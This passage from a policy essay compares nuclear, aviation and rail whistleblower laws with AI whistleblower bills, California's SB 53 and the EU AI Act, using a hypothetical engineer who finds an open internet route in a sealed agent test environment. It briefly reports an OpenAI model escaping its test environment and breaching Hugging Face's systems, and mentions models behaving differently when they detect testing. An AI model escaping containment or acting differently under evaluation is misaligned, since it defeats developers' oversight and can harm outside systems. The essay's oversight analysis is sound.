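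In the United States, an airline that retaliates against a pilot can owe years of back pay, as Exclusive Jets did, but it can lawfully ignore a NASA alert about a hazard. European law requires a company to carry out the corrective action it identifies, and the authority must step in if that isn't enough. However, some countries told the European Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time to analyze them.

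The reporting programs work best when everyone wants to fix the problem and the main obstacle is embarrassment or fear of a penalty. They are much less useful to someone like John Barnett, who said his managers at Boeing already knew about the defects and did not want to hear more. A mechanic who accuses managers of knowingly skipping inspections isn't admitting an honest error, and an airline representative would sit on the committee that read her report. She needs a regulator that will act on the accusation and a law that can get her job back if she is fired.

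The increase in European reports is much better established than any effect they have had on accidents. The Commission found that the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation took effect. It concluded that the Regulation had "likely" contributed, but said it could not separate the Regulation's effect from that of the rest of the safety system.

### Do workers trust the programs?

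The number of reports is a poor measure of trust. Annual reports in the European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, but many of them were compulsory. Most countries don't separate voluntary reports from compulsory ones, so the European Commission could not tell how many people had chosen to report.

NASA's figures are better evidence because its reporting system is voluntary. Still, a pilot may file a report to avoid a suspension, and may trust NASA without trusting the airline.

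A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's program, monthly reports dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), the foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had pushed up the January figure and that safety had improved, but acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part.

The Commission's review includes no survey of whether workers trust the people who handle their reports. A useful survey would ask workers whether they had made or seen a mistake in the past year that they did not report, and why. It would have to be anonymous and have a much higher response rate than some of the surveys at the Energy Department's sites. It should also give separate results for each occupation, since pilots, who send most of NASA's reports, may feel much safer reporting than mechanics, who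 send few.

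## Applying these designs to AI developers

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

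Nuclear plants and airlines operate under licenses and detailed technical rules, so a worker who sees something dangerous can often name a rule that it breaks. AI developers need no federal license. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI security provides for voluntary government reviews of new models and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A law that protected only reports of violations would therefore not cover reports of many of the dangers that AI staff are likely to notice.

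### The AI laws and bills so far

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public (US Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating on December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,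 2026). If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and is in force. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. Any employee may report a violation of these duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents may also report a danger that breaks no rule, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

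In the European Union, the AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act since August 2026. The directive covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and it protects relatives who might suffer in the worker's place. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Like AIR21, the directive concerns breaches, but the AI Act gives workers more possible breaches to report because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Some of the act's other duties do not apply yet.

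### An engineer's warning about a test environment

Suppose an engineer in California finds an open route to the internet in the sealed environment where her company tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. No agent has used the route, and no law or company policy forbids it. She emails her manager about it, and two weeks later the manager takes her off the project.

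The danger is realistic. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The nuclear, aviation and rail laws do not cover AI developers, so the table assumes Congress has copied their wording into a law for AI.

| Wording | Is her warning protected? | Reason |
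|---|---|---|
| Section 211 (nuclear) | Uncertain | She has no violation to allege, so she needs the catch-all clause |
| AIR21 (aviation) | No | Her report relates to no violation |
| Rail law | Yes, if she honestly believes it | The law protects reports of a hazardous condition |
| SB 53 | Doubtful | The danger may not be large enough, and she may not be a "covered employee" |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably | The open route may count as a security lapse |
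| EU rules | Possibly | She could reasonably believe that her employer had breached its duty to reduce risks |

Section 211's catch-all clause protects acts that carry out the purposes of the nuclear safety laws. A similar clause for AI developers would work only if Congress also passed an AI safety law whose purposes employees could carry out. Even then, a California engineer would have to deal with the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Sanders*, which looked for a close link between the worker's objection and a concrete, continuing danger. The open route is continuing, but her employer would reply that the danger is not concrete because no AI agent had tried to use it.

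SB 53 covers this kind of danger, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without human oversight. But the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that one escape could hurt more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence in advance. New York's whistleblower law, as LawAI points out, covers significant harm to even one person. Under SB 53, she would also have to be a "covered employee", which could mean nearly everyone who works on security or only a small safety team.

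Her position would improve if the company promised sealed test environments in its published framework. The open route would then be a violation that any employee could report. But because companies write some of the rules that their own staff can enforce, they have a reason to promise less. The arrangement is also fragile because a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, could override several state laws that impose duties on AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If those duties disappeared, workers would have no violations of them to report.

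The federal whistleblower bill would probably protect her, but only indirectly, because its clause on dangers covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to one. The company has had no chance to respond when the engineer sends her first email, so it could argue that she had nothing to report yet. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the phrase. It does not appear in the federal employees' law that supplied the rest of the standard, and it would let an employer defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They are right, because the earliest warning can still prevent the harm and so deserves the most protection.

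The bill's clause on security lapses has no such phrase and no danger threshold. It covers any lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A route that lets an agent out might also let a copy of the model out, so the engineer would be wise to mention that possibility in her email.

### Would a hazard standard invite vague claims?

AI companies can object that protecting hazard reports would turn ordinary disagreements into legal claims. Their staff often argue about whether a model is safe enough, and an employee who expects a bad review could first send a memo about "substantial danger", then claim the review was retaliation.

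Rail law protects honest hazard reports and is the best available test of whether such protection leads to a flood of complaints. It has not, and the number of rail complaints that OSHA docketed fell by more than half between fiscal years 2017 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 OSHA dismissed 68% of rail cases, the same share as in aviation, where the law protects only reports about violations. Rail workers won a settlement or merit finding in 14% of cases, compared with 19% in aviation, but another 9% of rail cases moved to federal court, an option airline workers do not have.

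The comparison is rough because many rail claims concern injury reports, which the rail law protects separately, and OSHA's tables don't show which clause each worker relied on.

AI hazards are also harder to check than railroad hazards. A track supervisor can walk out and look at the ground, but confirming that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may take weeks of experiments, and experts may still disagree about the result. The rail law's honest-belief standard is probably too loose for claims like these. The federal AI bill requires a reasonable belief, and its danger clause covers only dangers that are "substantial and specific", wording that has applied to federal employees for decades.

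If Congress deleted the phrase about the company's response, this standard would protect the engineer, because the engineer can point to a particular network route. It would not protect a general warning, such as the one posted by a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, which said AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill also does not cover public posts. Gitau and colleagues propose also protecting people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

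### Contractors and outside testers

If the engineer were a contractor, SB 53 would probably not protect her, even though AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). The federal bill, by contrast, covers independent contractors and former staff, and it defines an employer as almost any business that pays for someone's work. This definition avoids a gap in the nuclear and aviation laws, which can leave out a company that has not yet applied for a license or certificate.

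The bill still does not fully protect some of the best-placed witnesses. Developers let independent organizations evaluate models before release, often under a partnership with no payment. A researcher at one of these organizations might notice that the developer had reported only the favorable results. Because the bill treats whoever pays her as her employer, she would have a claim against her own organization but none against the developer, even if the developer had wanted her removed.

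The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Walter Tamosaitis's case addresses part of this problem by holding an employer liable if it punishes a worker to satisfy a client that wants to retaliate. But the developer could instead stop giving the organization access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement, and extending the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence that person's work under a contract. The remedy would be awkward, though, because a judge can order a company to rehire an engineer much more easily than to keep sharing an unreleased model with a critic.

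### Proof, deadlines and money

The contributing-factor test needs no changes for AI. The federal bill adopts AIR21's burdens of proof by cross-reference, and the reason for a dismissal can be as hard to establish at an AI company as at an airline. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the bill, she would need to show only that her objections played some part in the firing before the heavier burden of proof passed to OpenAI.

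Gitau and colleagues would also presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help workers who cannot obtain internal emails. It would also protect employees for 90 days if they file a report to head off a bad review, which is the abuse companies fear most. Judges already treat suspicious timing as evidence of retaliation, so the added protection may not justify that risk.

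Borrowing AIR21's procedure brings in its faults too, including the 90-day limit for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. The AI bill appears to allow up to six years, but that limit applies to lawsuits, which a worker can bring only after filing with the department and waiting 180 days. Congress set a separate 180-day filing limit for corporate fraud whistleblowers, who use the same procedure. Unless it also sets a longer limit for AI workers, one who relied on the six years could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim. AIR21's enforcement clauses also refer only to final orders, so an AI company might be able to ignore a preliminary order to reinstate a worker.

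The bill's kick-out, which lets a worker take a delayed complaint to court, is better than any in the industry laws. It is available after 180 days, compared with 210 for railroads and a year for nuclear plants, and either side can have a jury. The earlier exit matters because the bill would give OSHA's already small whistleblower staff a 26th law to enforce. California has an even faster remedy, since a judge can order an employer to stop retaliating while the case continues. Under section 1107.1, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, an appeal does not suspend that order, whereas an employer's objection in a nuclear case does suspend an order.

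The older remedies are poorly suited to how AI developers pay their staff. The bill would double back pay, but courts have not settled whether a whistleblower can recover unvested company shares, which may be worth far more than a senior employee's salary. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about ten minutes of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 classes as large. Gitau and colleagues suggest a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. That maximum would rise with a company's revenue, unlike the rail law's $250,000 cap on punitive damages.

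SB 53 handles confidentiality agreements, the main grievance in the 2024 letter, better than the federal bill does. It forbids developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from disclosing these dangers, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The federal bill voids agreements that waive its protections, including agreements to arbitrate first, but it does not expressly forbid companies from asking employees to sign them, and an employee who has signed one may not know it is void.

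### Who would judge the warning

The NRC made mistakes at Davis-Besse, but its engineers could assess a cracked nozzle. California sends companies' incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services and whistleblowers' reports of catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law.

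The federal whistleblower bill also drops AIR21's link between the Labor Department and the safety regulator. The department would notify the people named in the complaint, including the employer, rather than the FAA, presumably because there is no AI regulator to notify. OSHA could therefore investigate the engineer's removal and approve a settlement without anyone qualified to judge the open route hearing about it.

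*The Frontier Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would fill part of this gap. A new under secretary of commerce would take confidential reports of serious incidents from developers and the public. The official would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review anyone else's. The engineer might still not qualify, because this channel is for incidents and none has happened yet.

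The largest developers would also have to hire government-licensed verifiers, with access to unredacted records, to assess their safety work at least every six months. The verifiers would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, as Little Harbor did at Millstone. The verifiers could give the engineer a technically competent person to talk to, though the company would be that person's client. Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

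### Power to stop a test

The NRC could keep Millstone closed because the plant needed its permission to restart, but AI developers need no such permission that the government could withhold. OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has sought to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

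Several proposals would create the authority to stop AI systems or the means to do so. The proposals' terms in the table come from the text of the Frontier Act, from WLRN and MeriTalk, and from Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on Politico's reporting.

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it reach the engineer's test? |
|---|---|---|
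| Frontier Act | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk is that serious |
| American AI Security Act | Require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release | Probably not, because the test takes place before the review |
| Anthropic's proposal, as reported | Let federal judges block a model that poses an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Only if the risk is that large and the power covers internal tests |
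| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to maintain ways to shut their systems down | It would make stopping easier |

An AI regulator needs authority over what companies do internally, as well as the power to review products before release, because AI systems can do harm before customers get them. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during testing. The NRC has this kind of authority over reactors that are still under construction.

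Another weakness of the American AI Security Act is that the developer could release the model if the NSA did not finish its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Delay would therefore help the developer, whereas at Millstone it cost the company money and gave it a reason to cooperate. Overstretched agencies often miss their deadlines, as OSHA's record shows.

None of these powers would help the engineer on the day she finds the open route. The pipeline inspector in Oklahoma had authority to stop work on the spot, and railroad workers may refuse to work in imminent danger. The AI whistleblower bill has no refusal clause. Gitau and colleagues want it to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, but running this test would break no law. The rail law's conditions would be a better model if they covered more than danger of death or serious injury, since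 an agent might break into another company's computers. Developers could also give their testers stop-work authority without waiting for Congress.

### Reports without blame

If the engineer had instead left the route open herself by mistake, she would be in much the same position as the mechanic who missed a bolt, and engineers at other companies may have made the same error. A House bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary program to collect reports of AI flaws and support a national database of them, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. NIST is a sensible counterpart to NASA because it sets standards and does not punish anyone.

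AI engineers would need a different incentive to report, however. Pilots report to NASA partly because doing so can protect them from a license suspension, which AI engineers do not face. Engineers are more likely to fear being fired, or being sued for revealing confidential information. Congress should therefore copy the European aviation rule that forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The committee's summary of the House bill does not mention any such protection.

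The Frontier Act would make companies responsible for reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, and for telling law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The under secretary would send Congress anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting by January 2028. Aggregated information would not have saved TWA Flight 514, because its crew needed to know about a confusing instruction for a specific approach to one airport.

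AI developers have a better reason than airlines to withhold details temporarily, because publishing an unrepaired security hole shows attackers where it is. Drawing on NASA's alerts, the program could privately warn every developer that might have the same hole, then publish the details once they have had time to fix it.
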